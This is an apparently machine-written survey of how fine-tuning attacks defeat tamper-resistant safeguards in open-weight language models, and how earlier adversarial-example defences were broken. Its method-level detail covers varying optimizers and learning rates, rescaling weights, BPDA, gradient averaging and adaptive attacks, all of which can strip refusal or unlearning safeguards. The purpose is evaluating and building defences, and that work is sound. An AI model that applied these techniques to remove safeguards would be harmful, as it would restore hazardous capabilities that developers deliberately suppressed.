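# Gradient masking versus genuine resistance to fine-tuning in tamper-resistant language models

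## What it means for a model to resist fine-tuning

A large language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, which its developer sets by training. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and change. Developers usually build safeguards into such models by training them to refuse certain requests or by trying to remove dangerous knowledge. But anyone who has the weights can continue the training, and a little more is often enough to undo the safeguard. A tamper-resistant model is one whose developer has tried to prevent this. Some of these models performed well in their developers' own tests but failed when other researchers changed small details of the attack. A safeguard that passes such tests may therefore resist further training in general, or it may block only the particular training procedures tested. Gradient masking is one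 form of the second case, in which the signals that guide training have become misleading but a different procedure would succeed.

The developer of a closed model can filter inputs and outputs, watch for misuse, and withdraw a bad version, as OpenAI did in 2025 when an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. The developer loses these protections once the weights are public. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that users can switch off an external filter and that nobody can recall the copies already in circulation. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, for example, had more than 3 million downloads a month. Any protection an open-weight model has must therefore be in the weights themselves. Casper and colleagues add that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so tamper resistance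 only means resistance up to some fine-tuning budget.

### Fine-tuning and the attacker's choices

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data. It starts from a loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts that data. The gradient of the loss gives the direction in which a small change of the weights would raise the loss fastest, and the procedure moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction. Then it computes a fresh gradient at the new position and moves again. One step of the simplest version is

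θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ)

where θₜ stands for all the weights after t steps, ∇L for the gradient of the loss, and η for the learning rate, which scales the size of each move. A run can take a few dozen steps or many thousands. The gradient carries information only about the immediate neighbourhood of the current weights, and this is what makes it possible for a defence to interfere with it.

The attacker chooses the fine-tuning data and many of the training settings. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-tested two published defences and listed the settings of their attacks on one of them: dataset, learning rate, learning-rate schedule, optimizer, number of steps, batch size, and whether to train all the weights.

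The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into updates. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) applies the formula above to a small random set of examples at a time. AdamW, a common choice for language models, keeps running averages of past gradients and rescales the update of each weight separately, so the two can take quite different paths from the same starting weights. The schedule changes the learning rate during the run. Warmup starts it very small and raises it over the first steps, and decay lowers it afterwards. Batch size is the number of examples behind each gradient, so 1,000 steps with batches of 64 use 64,000 examples. Training software normally shuffles the data, so two runs with identical settings can end with different weights. The attacker can either update every weight (full fine-tuning) or use LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed.

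*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) counts any modification of a model's weights or internal representations as tampering. Fine-tuning is therefore only one kind of tampering, but most of the evidence concerns it.

### Unlearning and WMDP-Bio

A model that has learned to refuse still holds the knowledge it declines to share. Unlearning aims further: it is training meant to remove a body of knowledge from the model. It typically uses two collections of text, a forget set for what the model should lose and a retain set for what it should stay good at. The method of Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, minimises a sum of two losses:

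L = L_forget + α L_retain

The forget term acts on the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while reading a text. On hazardous text, it pushes them in the direction that separates a prompt about being a novice from a prompt about being an expert. The retain term penalises any change in the activations on ordinary text, and α sets the balance between the two terms.

The same paper supplied the test on which much of this research relies, WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy). *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) counts 1,273 multiple-choice questions in its biology part, WMDP-Bio. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%, and successful unlearning should bring accuracy down to about that level. Experts wrote the questions about knowledge that leads up to the dangerous material or lies close to it, rather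 than about how to make a weapon, on the theory that a model without this knowledge will also lack the dangerous knowledge. The biology forget set consists of the research papers behind the questions, and the matching retain set consists of general biology papers.

On Zephyr-7B, a small open model, Li and colleagues' method cut WMDP-Bio accuracy from 65.5% to 29.3%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. (For this they used Wikipedia text as the retain set, because it worked better than the biology papers.)

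Li and colleagues take a low WMDP score as a sign that the model probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but a high score does not necessarily make a model dangerous, since it may be unable to combine facts into a plan. Even a low score is weaker evidence than it seems, because Qi and colleagues found a model that scored at chance in the standard question format and well above chance in another. *SHRED* (2026), a paper on a different unlearning method, found that a substantial fraction of WMDP questions depend on knowledge from outside the forget set. Removing everything in the forget set would then not be enough to lower a model's score to chance, which is 25%.

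### Three explanations for a failed attack

Suppose a model scores 27% on WMDP-Bio, and still scores 27% after someone fine-tunes it on biology papers for 1,000 steps. This could happen in at least three ways.

One reason fine-tuning can fail is gradient masking. Weights that would let the model answer the questions are close to the released weights, but following the gradient moves the optimizer away from them or past them. For example, if the loss is extremely steep at the released weights, the first few updates can be so large that they break the model, and the remaining 990 or so steps train a broken model. The idea comes from research on adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to fool a classifier), where the usual term since 2018 has been "obfuscated gradients".

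A model can also resist fine-tuning when the gradient is accurate but progress is slow. The largest learning rate at which training stays stable depends on curvature, which is how fast the gradient changes as the weights move. Where curvature is high, long steps overshoot, so the attacker has to take shorter steps and needs more of them. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) analyses resistance as slowed convergence. In its analysis, the bound on the number of steps grows with curvature even for the best possible method that uses only gradients.

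The third explanation is absent knowledge, meaning that the model never learned the material or no longer holds it, so the attacker has to teach it from scratch. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest case. It filtered documents about dual-use biology out of the training text, then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of biothreat-related text. They could still use such knowledge when the prompt supplied it, so the filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to work with them.

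The three explanations predict different things when the attack changes.

| | Another optimizer or other settings | A larger budget | Training on unrelated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient masking | Some ordinary setting restores the capability quickly | More steps with the failing setting may never help; more attempts with other settings do | The capability can return, since it never left |
| Slowed convergence | Every optimizer in the affected class is slow; a method outside the class may be fast | The loss keeps falling, and recovery comes late | Little returns within the budget; if the slowdown affects the whole model, the unrelated task is slow to learn too |
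| Absent knowledge | Speed varies, but no setting supplies the missing facts | Recovery follows the amount of relevant material in the attacker's data | Nothing returns |

In practice, the table's categories can overlap. High curvature can produce both masking and slow convergence, because it forces training to use short steps and makes runs that begin with long steps fail. The effect is masking if some ordinary choice of settings brings training back to normal speed, and slow convergence otherwise.

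Qi and colleagues proposed the test with unrelated data. They argue that if a model has truly lost the information about a task, training on data that lacks this information should not restore the ability. The argument is sound, but it requires the data to be unrelated to the task. A retain set of general biology papers may well teach a model something that helps with WMDP-Bio, especially if many of the questions draw on knowledge from outside the forget set. A small gain after such training therefore proves little, but a return to the original score is hard to explain unless the model still had the knowledge.

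Absent knowledge is the least straightforward of the three because it does not guarantee a slow recovery. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample small enough to check by hand. The input X is +1 or −1, the right answer is X itself, and the model outputs aX. The input therefore contains all the information the task needs. The developer releases the model with a = 0, so it outputs zero for every input and holds no information about the answer. The loss is ½(a − 1)², so the gradient at a = 0 is −1, and one step with a learning rate of 1 moves a to 1, where every answer is right.

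Rosati and colleagues also fine-tuned the models from *Deep Ignorance* on WMDP-Bio for 293 steps of SGD. The filtered model reached 58.5% accuracy on the training data and the unfiltered one 68.9%. When they rescaled some of the filtered model's internal weights before fine-tuning, in a way that left its outputs unchanged, it reached 69.3%. On held-out questions, the rescaled model still scored lower than the unfiltered one, with 54.0% against 60.0%. Rosati and colleagues suggest that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance once one allows for such rescaling. Three runs per condition at one small training budget seem too little evidence for that, given the remaining gap. But the facts removed by filtering clearly did not account for all of the original difference in how fast the models learned.

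### Genuine resistance as a claim with quantifiers

"This model resists fine-tuning" is too vague to test. Rosati and colleagues make it precise with a recovery time: the number of steps a given attack needs to bring the loss on the attacker's data down to a set threshold. For a family of attacks, the fastest member counts. A guarantee about a single specified attack is "attack-relative" in their terms, and a robust one has to hold for every attack in the family. Adding data, compute and usefulness to this gives a working definition of genuine resistance:

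> The released model is useful. Fine-tuning it with any optimizer and settings in a stated class, within a stated budget of steps, data and compute, either leaves the capability below a stated threshold or makes the model no longer useful.

Both the released model and the attacked model have to be useful, for different reasons. Without the first requirement, a developer could resist every attack by overwriting the weights with noise, as *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) observes. The second is needed because, as Hossain and colleagues found, an attack can produce a model that complies with harmful requests but is too damaged to help much with them. They count an attack only if the score on a general knowledge test drops by no more than a tenth.

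The attacker's budget is harder to specify. Tamirisa and colleagues assume an attacker will not spend a significant fraction of the model's original training cost, since anyone with that much money could train a model without safeguards. This still allows a very wide range of budgets. Casper and colleagues note that evaluators variously count tokens, steps, compute or effort, and that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. An attack that requires many steps is therefore not necessarily difficult to carry out.

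A claim that a model resists every attack within a budget also has to cover random variation between runs. Rosati and colleagues' recovery time averages the loss over the randomness of the attack, which suits a developer worried about ordinary users damaging the model by accident. However, a determined attacker can repeat a run with a different data order and keep the best result. For a security claim, the attacker's best run therefore matters more than the average one, and the repeats should count towards the budget.

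No list of failed attacks can establish a claim of this form. Three optimizers, five learning rates, three schedules, three batch sizes, and the choice between full fine-tuning and LoRA already make 270 combinations, before anyone varies the data or its order, and the learning rate can take any value in between. Changing one setting can reverse the result. In the February 2026 experiments of Rosati and colleagues, a Llama model treated with an unlearning method called RMU was still below 60% on WMDP-Bio after 510 steps at the lowest learning rate, but passed 60% in about 40 steps at five times that rate. An evaluator who had tried only the lowest rate would have reported a fairly durable safeguard.

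A failed attack is stronger evidence of resistance the more likely it was to find a weakness if one existed. Twenty near-copies of one attack therefore add little to the first. A search for the worst case adds more. Hossain and colleagues ran 40 trials for each pairing of model and attack, and for all 21 models at least one attack succeeded while leaving the model's general abilities largely intact. It also matters who runs the attacks. According to Casper and colleagues, papers that propose a defence often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples, while the best result under testing by others is around several hundred steps. Proving that no attack in a class can work, rather than that none has worked so far, takes a mathematical argument that covers the whole class.

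A single successful attack refutes a claim of resistance, provided the attack belongs to the stated class, stays within the budget and leaves the model useful. The developer can then legitimately fall back on a narrower claim. Qi and colleagues compare such a claim to the TL-15 rating for safes, which certifies that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. But the narrower claim still has to cover the methods that attackers are likely to use. A claim that holds only if nobody uses LoRA, which comes with standard training software, may be true and still give no protection against a deliberate attacker.

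## 2016 to 2020: how defences against adversarial examples were undone

Researchers working on image classifiers encountered misleading gradients several years before anyone trained language models to resist fine-tuning. An adversarial example is an input altered to fool a classifier, often so slightly that a person may not see the change. A classifier might label an altered photograph of a cat a truck, for instance. Researchers proposed many defences between 2016 and 2020, but a good number seemed to work only because they spoiled the gradients attackers followed.

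### Attacks that follow the gradient of the input

An attack on a classifier usually changes the input rather than the weights, but it uses gradients in much the same way as fine-tuning does. The attacker computes how the loss would change with each pixel, then moves all the pixels a little in the direction that raises the loss. The standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats the step

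xₜ₊₁ = Proj(xₜ + α · normalise(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

where xₜ is the image after t steps, y its correct label and α the step size. Proj brings the image back within a permitted distance ε of the original whenever a step leaves that range. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a common limit is ε = 0.031, or about 8 of 256 brightness levels for each pixel. Researchers usually report the accuracy a classifier keeps under attack, so a successful attack pushes the figure towards zero.

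Attackers use the gradient because an image can be changed in too many ways to try them all. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny colour photographs, consists of 3,072 numbers, and the time an exhaustive search takes grows exponentially with that count. One backward pass through the network shows the effect of slightly changing each number. An attacker who knows the weights (a white-box attacker) has little reason to use anything else, so a defence can do well in tests merely by making this gradient useless.

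### Defensive distillation

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) used the name gradient masking for defences that leave a model without useful gradients. They argued that the inputs that fool the model still exist, and that an attacker can find them without the gradient. In their attack, they sent images to the target model, trained a substitute network on the target's answers, computed adversarial examples on the substitute and tried them on the target.

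One of their target models was trained on adversarial examples with perturbations of 0.15. Direct attacks with perturbations of 0.3 succeeded on 10.1% of images, while attacks of the same size transferred from the substitute succeeded on 38.5%. The direct attacker did much worse despite knowing far more about the model, so the model's own gradients must have been misleading. When the target was trained with perturbations of 0.3, direct attacks of that size succeeded on only 0.9% of images and transferred attacks on 1.3%.

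Defensive distillation was then one of the two most successful defences. Developers train one network, use its output probabilities as labels to train a second, and deploy the second. During training, they divide each network's final scores by a temperature T, for example 100, before turning them into probabilities. Training makes the scores about 100 times larger to offset the division, and they stay that large when the developers deploy the second network without it.

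Oversized scores make the gradient vanish. In a two-class classifier, if the right class leads by 5 points, its probability changes by about 0.007 for each point of score. If it leads by 500, the rate is about 10⁻²¹⁷, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence had withstood a second attack, the fast gradient sign method. But that method takes a single step along the gradient, so it also fails when the gradient vanishes.

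The same month, Carlini and Wagner (2016) explained in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* why the attack used in the original tests had failed. It chose pixels by their effect on the raw scores, and when those scores were inflated, it gave weight to changes that did not affect the output. Carlini and Wagner instead divided the scores by T, to keep the gradient from vanishing, and then took the gradient at the output. Dividing by T does not change the order of the scores, so an image that fools the rescaled network also fools the original. With these changes and a simpler rule for picking pixels, the attack's success rate on the distilled network rose from 0.45% to 96.4%. The modified attack succeeded 86% of the time on an ordinary network, so distillation had added no protection. In a longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016),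 they presented three more attacks that always succeeded, with or without distillation.

### Obfuscated gradients

By 2018, developers routinely tested new defences against iterative attacks such as PGD. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-examined nine defences from papers at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The developers had claimed, without mathematical proof, that these defences were robust against white-box attackers. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, the paper's term for gradients that a defence's design makes useless. Athalye and colleagues identified three types and developed a technique to overcome each.

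Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because the defence contains a step without a usable derivative, or numerically unstable arithmetic. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000 at ten levels. A small change in the pixel usually leaves these digits unchanged and only occasionally flips one, so the slope is zero almost everywhere. Athalye and colleagues ran images forward through the real encoding but substituted a continuous ramp when computing the gradient backwards, a method they called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The resulting gradient is slightly wrong at every step but accurate enough for an attack that takes many steps. The developers' own attack had left the classifier with 50% accuracy at ε = 0.031, and BPDA left it with 0%.

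Stochastic gradients come from randomness at the time of use. One defence resized each image by a random amount and added a random border, so that a perturbation computed for one version might fail on the next. Its developers attacked a small fixed set of versions, which left 32.8% accuracy, and called an attack over many more "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over fresh random draws at each step. This works because the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients:

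∇E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))]

where t is a random transformation and f the classifier. Accuracy fell to 0%.

Gradients can explode or vanish when a defence runs a very long computation, because the backward pass multiplies a factor from every stage. Defense-GAN uses a generator, a network G that turns a list of numbers z into an image. Before classifying an input, it searches in many small steps for the z whose image G(z) is closest to the input, then classifies that image instead. Differentiating through the whole search makes the gradient explode or vanish. An attacker can avoid this with reparameterization, searching over z directly for an image that is close to the original but misclassified, which requires differentiating through G only once.

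This attack always worked against an idealised Defense-GAN that finds the closest image exactly. The real program finds it only approximately, and its errors changed the adversarial images enough to make the attack fail. Athalye and colleagues then used BPDA, which succeeded on 45% of images. The evidence for reparameterization is therefore weaker than for the other two techniques, and part of Defense-GAN's remaining robustness came from imprecise computation.

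The table gives the accuracy Athalye and colleagues measured for each method. Datasets and perturbation limits differ, so the numbers cannot be used to rank the defences.

| Method | Gradient problem | Images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Input transformations | Shattered | ImageNet | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (a detector) | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
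| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Exploding or vanishing | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Exploding or vanishing | MNIST | 55% |
| Adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

They counted six of the seven obfuscated methods as completely circumvented and Defense-GAN as partly circumvented.

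### Why adversarial training survived

Both methods without a gradient problem train the classifier on adversarial examples. The stronger one solves

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

where θ stands for the weights and δ for a perturbation within the limit. An inner loop runs PGD to find a damaging perturbation, and an outer loop adjusts the weights so that the classifier gets the perturbed image right. Nothing in this procedure blocks or randomises the gradient. Attacks still fooled the classifier on more than half of the images, but that was consistent with its developers' claims, and they had already run all the checks for masking that Athalye and colleagues recommend.

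The protection from adversarial training depends on the strength of the attack in the inner loop. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 80%, but BPDA reduced this to 30%, lower than adversarial training achieves on its own. The classifier had been trained against the developers' weaker attack, so it had never learned to handle a stronger one. Later meta-learned defences against fine-tuning have the same two loops, with simulated fine-tuning on the inside, so the same question arises about how strong the simulated attack was.

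According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adversarial training still withstands adaptive attacks, but it scales poorly to large models, protects only against the kind of perturbation used in training, and reduces accuracy on ordinary images.

### Warning signs of masking

Athalye and colleagues listed five results that should make an evaluator distrust the gradients. In each, an attacker with more information or more freedom does no better than one with less.

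- One-step attacks beat iterative ones. An iterative attack can do everything a single step can, so if it does worse, it has probably become stuck.
- Black-box attacks, which do not use the model's gradients, beat white-box attacks. A white-box attacker could always ignore the extra information.
- Attacks with no limit on the perturbation fail to reach 100% success. Without a limit the attacker can replace the image altogether, and no classifier should survive that.
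- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none. They suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the permitted range.
- Raising the perturbation limit does not raise the success rate.

They caution that a defence could show none of the listed signs and still be masking its gradients.

### Testing without gradients

In the same month, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, reached similar conclusions by a different route. They defined a model's obscurity to an attack as the gap between two losses:

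obscurity = loss on the worst permitted inputs − loss on the inputs the attack finds

Nobody can compute the first term exactly for a large network, but any stronger attack gives a lower bound on it. A defence with high obscurity has many adversarial examples that the evaluator's attack misses. Uesato and colleagues suggest that, before running anything, evaluators ask whether their attack would find such examples if they existed.

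Their stronger attack, SPSA, does not compute gradients. It picks a random direction, compares the loss a short distance forward and a short distance back, and uses the difference to estimate the slope. Averaging these estimates over many random directions gives a direction to move in. Because the two points are a short distance apart, the method can detect a drop in the loss beyond a flat stretch or a tiny bump, where the exact gradient gives no useful direction.

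SPSA cut the accuracy of PixelDefend, which cleans up images before classifying them, from 75% to 10%, and that of a defence based on JPEG compression from 15% to 0%. A third defence, which used a denoiser, had won a competition against more than 100 attacks. It kept 75% accuracy when its developers tested it with attacks computed on the undefended classifier, but ordinary PGD through the whole system, including the denoiser, was enough to reduce its accuracy to 0%.

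The most useful result for judging genuine robustness came from adversarial training. Only 0.2% of images were ones where SPSA, a gradient-free attack, succeeded and PGD, a gradient-based attack, failed, so a method with quite different weaknesses found almost nothing new. This is limited evidence of robustness, because gradient-free search is orders of magnitude less efficient than gradient-based search and can fail simply because it runs out of time.

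### Adaptive attacks as the standard

In 2016, Carlini and Wagner advised developers to find out why an attack fails and to look for an argument that nobody could adapt it to succeed. Athalye and colleagues turned this into a requirement. They defined an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of how it works. They also asked evaluators to count an image as safe only if every attack fails on it. If one attack fools the classifier on half of the images and a second fools it on the other half, each alone leaves 50% accuracy, but together they leave 0%.

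Testing defences with adaptive attacks quickly became standard, but the tests were often too weak. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, estimate that the share of defence papers with such tests rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Using existing techniques, they substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen defences they examined from leading conferences, most of which had already been tested with adaptive attacks. The original evaluators had mostly chosen an unsuitable loss, stopped the attack too early or reused an attack designed for another defence.

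One of the thirteen trained several networks to disagree with one another, and its developers reported 48.4% accuracy. They had used three iterative attacks so similar that if one failed the others probably would too, and had run each for only 10 steps. Tramèr and colleagues changed the settings one after another:

| Change, added to the previous ones | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
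| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts for each image | 7% |
| A different kind of attack on the remaining images | 5% |
| Repeats of that attack | 0% |

Changing only the attack's step size removed nearly half of the apparent robustness. Step size plays the same role in the attack as learning rate does in fine-tuning, so this is the closest precedent for a tamper-resistance result that depends on the attacker's settings.

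Another defence, based on error-correcting codes, kept nearly 40% accuracy at ε = 0.5, a limit that allows an attacker to turn every image into the same uniform grey. No classifier can tell identical images apart, so the attack must have been failing. The developers had cited these results as evidence against gradient masking, because accuracy fell as ε grew. The attack failed because of a numerically unstable series of logarithms at the end of the network. Once Tramèr and colleagues removed the logarithms and strengthened the attack, accuracy at ε = 0.031 dropped from the reported 57% to under 5%.

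A third defence masked gradients on purpose, using a function that makes the loss jump when the input changes slightly. Averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points around each image smoothed out the jumps. Accuracy under attack fell from a claimed 50% to 0.16%, even though this version of the defence also included adversarial training.

A defence built on adversarially trained detectors kept some of its robustness, which fell from 30% to 11% in one version and from 55% to 37% in another. Doubling the number of attack steps and adding restarts lowered these figures by only about one more percentage point. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the final figures were close to the defence's true robustness, partly because it was simple and contained nothing likely to disturb a gradient. They also concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, since no single strategy would have worked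 on all thirteen defences.

### Masking without a defence

Masking can also appear in models that nobody has tried to defend. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary classifiers to decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. Standard white-box attacks failed on the three convolutional networks (a common type of image classifier), and on some images they failed even with no limit on the size of the perturbation. For one of these networks, the gradient at the first step of PGD was exactly zero on all 1,000 bubbles tested, 500 marked and 500 blank.

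The standard attacks failed for a similar reason to the one for distillation. The gradient of the loss with respect to the final scores is the predicted probability minus the correct answer. The task is so easy that the network's confidence rounds to exactly 1, which makes this difference exactly 0. The backward pass multiplies everything else by that 0, so the attack gets no gradient to follow. A loss based on differences between the raw scores restored a usable gradient. An evaluator who saw only the standard attacks fail could have wrongly concluded that plain training makes ballot scanners secure.

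A defence can also survive adaptive attacks. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress an image before classifying it. One lost its robustness under adaptive attacks, but another held up. Attacks that used the second defence's true gradients were the most effective or nearly so, as expected when a defence doesn't mask its gradients. Evaluations of defences against the reconstruction of private training images have repeated the older mistake. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) argues that evaluators kept the attack and its settings fixed while the defences changed the gradients, which made the defences look stronger than they were.

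### From inputs to weights

Each of the five warning signs has a counterpart in fine-tuning, but the counterparts are less conclusive because ordinary training problems can produce the same results.

| Sign in attacks on inputs | Counterpart in fine-tuning | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| One-step attacks beat iterative ones | A few updates restore more of the capability than a long run | The long run overfits or becomes unstable |
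| Gradient-free attacks beat gradient-based ones | A search that ignores gradients restores more than fine-tuning does | Poor settings in the fine-tuning run |
| Unlimited attacks stay below 100% | With ample steps and data, the model still learns less than an undefended one | The data lacks facts that the undefended model already knew |
| Random sampling succeeds where gradients fail | Random changes to the weights bring the capability back | Chance variation in a multiple-choice score |
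| A higher limit brings no more success | More steps, more data or a higher learning rate bring no gain | The learning rate is too high for any model, or the data is uninformative |

Training an undefended model in the same way helps to separate these causes. If it becomes unstable at the same learning rate, the instability can't be attributed to the defence. A failed gradient-free search is weaker evidence of resistance when the search is over weights rather than images, because a language model has billions of weights, while a small image has a few thousand pixel values. Researchers have nevertheless since tried gradient-free attacks on language models.

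The comparison with fine-tuning is weakest on the limits placed on the attacker. An altered image must stay within a distance ε of the original so that its label remains correct, but an attacker can change a model's weights by any amount as long as the model remains useful. The attacker is limited instead by budget, a kind of limit that Athalye and colleagues explicitly reject. They write that a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. By this standard, slowing the convergence of fine-tuning would not count as robustness, though it may be exactly what the developer of an open-weight model claims to do. Their objection still applies when the attack is cheap, since raising its cost from $50 to $500 would stop few people.

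Fine-tuning can also move the weights further from their starting point than an attack moves an image, which stays within a small region around the original even if the attack takes thousands of steps. A fine-tuning run can leave the region in which the defence was trained, so a misleading gradient at the released weights may affect only the first few updates, though those can be enough to break the model. In December 2024, researchers who re-tested TAR, the method of Tamirisa and colleagues, found a gradient spike of this kind.

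The attack techniques of 2018 do not carry over directly either. Obfuscated gradients, in the strict sense of Athalye and colleagues, come from a component that the attacker can identify and then replace or average over. A language model trained to resist fine-tuning usually has a standard architecture, and any masking is in its learned weights. The attacker therefore has no separate component to replace, and has to change the optimizer, its settings or the data instead.

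A successful fine-tuning attack is harder to interpret than a successful attack on an image classifier, because the model may have learned the material from the attacker's data rather than retained it from earlier training. An attack on an image doesn't change the classifier's weights, so the classifier would already have misclassified any adversarial example the attack finds.

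## 2022 to mid-2024: the first models trained to resist fine-tuning

In 2022, researchers began to apply the two loops of adversarial training to fine-tuning. The inner loop ran a short simulated fine-tuning attack, and the outer loop adjusted the model's starting weights to make such attacks less effective. The technique came from meta-learning, a branch of machine learning that normally aims to make models easier to fine-tune.

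### Meta-learning and the reversed objective

In *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (2017), Finn, Abbeel and Levine described MAML, a method for finding starting weights from which a model can learn a new task from a few examples. The inner loop copies the weights θ and takes one or more ordinary gradient steps on a task i:

θ′ᵢ = θ − α ∇Lᵢ(θ)

The outer loop measures how well the adapted weights θ′ᵢ do on fresh examples of each task, and changes the original weights to lower that loss:

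θ ← θ − β ∇_θ Σᵢ Lᵢ(θ′ᵢ)

Here α and β are the two learning rates. The starting weights need to perform well only after adaptation. In one experiment, each task was to fit a different sine wave from a few points. Finn and colleagues simulated only one step in the inner loop, but the model kept improving when they fine-tuned it for longer. The defences described below rely on a similar extrapolation, from short simulated attacks to much longer real ones.

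The outer gradient is expensive because θ′ itself depends on a gradient taken at θ. With one inner step, the chain rule gives

∇_θ L(θ′) = (I − αH) ∇L(θ′)

where I is the identity matrix and H contains the second derivatives of the loss at θ, which describe its curvature there. The first-order shortcut drops αH. It computes the gradient at the adapted weights and applies it to the starting weights as if they were the same point. On a standard image test with one example per class, Finn and colleagues got 48.07% accuracy with the shortcut and 48.70% without it, and the shortcut made the network computation about a third faster.

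To block a task instead, the developer reverses the sign of the outer objective for that task and adds an ordinary loss for whatever the model should still do well:

minimise over θ: −E[L_harmful(θ after fine-tuning)] + μ L_useful(θ)

E is the average over simulated attacks, and μ sets the balance. Training now optimizes for starting weights that lead to a high loss after fine-tuning.

Reversing the objective makes the problem harder in a way the formula doesn't show. Someone who downloads a MAML model wants it to learn and will use the settings it was made for, but an attacker will use any settings that work. The shortcut is also riskier here because it ignores curvature at the starting weights, which matters little when fine-tuning goes smoothly but may matter a lot when the aim is to make fine-tuning difficult.

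### MLAC: blocking one task in a small language model

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, proposed making a harmful task so costly to fine-tune that an attacker would do as well to start from scratch. The extra cost could be in data, if the model needs more examples, or in compute, if training converges more slowly. Their algorithm, meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), repeats four steps:

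1. Give a copy of the model an output layer for the harmful task and choose how the simulated attacker will adapt it.
2. Fine-tune the copy on the harmful task for K steps.
3. After each step, correct the copy's predictions with the best available linear adjustment and record the loss.
4. Change the original weights so that the recorded losses rise while the loss on the useful task falls.

The correction in step 3, called calibration, makes the simulated attacker stronger. Without it, the outer loop could raise the loss by making the model consistently confuse two labels, which a real attacker could undo by swapping them back.

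Henderson and colleagues tested MLAC on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, using professional biographies labelled with each person's profession and gender. The model was meant to stay good at identifying profession but resist learning to identify gender. They replaced all pronouns with "they" and "their" because otherwise even a randomly initialised network could identify gender with over 90% accuracy after ten examples, so a pre-trained model would have had almost no advantage for MLAC to remove.

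After 50,000 steps of meta-training, the researchers attacked the model with an automated search of 50 fine-tuning runs. The search varied the learning rate, batch size, number of steps and which layers to freeze. It chose settings using the same data that determined the final score, which favours the attacker. The researchers repeated the search six times with different random seeds and samples.

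When fine-tuned to identify gender, the blocked model did about as poorly as a randomly initialised one, however much data the attacker had. Adversarial censoring, an older method that removes information from a model's internal representations without simulating fine-tuning, had no visible effect. This method is equivalent to MLAC with K = 0 and no calibration, so the protection must have come from the simulated attacks. Simulating 16 steps was enough to protect against attacks of up to 1,000 steps. The blocked model also learned to identify professions from a few examples better than ordinary BERT-tiny did, but it had an unfair advantage because its meta-training included that task.

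Henderson and colleagues wanted the released weights to sit at a poor local optimum or saddle point in the harmful task's loss landscape, where fine-tuning would get stuck. They acknowledged that an attacker could escape by resetting part of the network, but expected this to destroy some of the value of pre-training. Their goal was close to gradient masking, since a better solution for the harmful task exists but the gradient doesn't lead to it.

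When Tamirisa and colleagues later tried the reversed loss on a large language model, training made the attacker's loss explode during the first few simulated steps, but the loss stayed low at later steps, so they used an entropy loss instead. An attacker who gets past such a brief spike faces little further resistance.

### SOPHON: image classifiers and image generators

*SOPHON* (Deng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) used the same two loops on larger vision models, with a wider range of simulated attacks. Each inner loop fine-tuned the model for 50 steps with the Adam optimizer, a close relative of AdamW, with random learning rates and batch sizes. The outer loop added up the losses measured after each of the 50 steps, so that an attacker would gain nothing by stopping early. It used the first-order shortcut and alternated with ordinary training on the original task.

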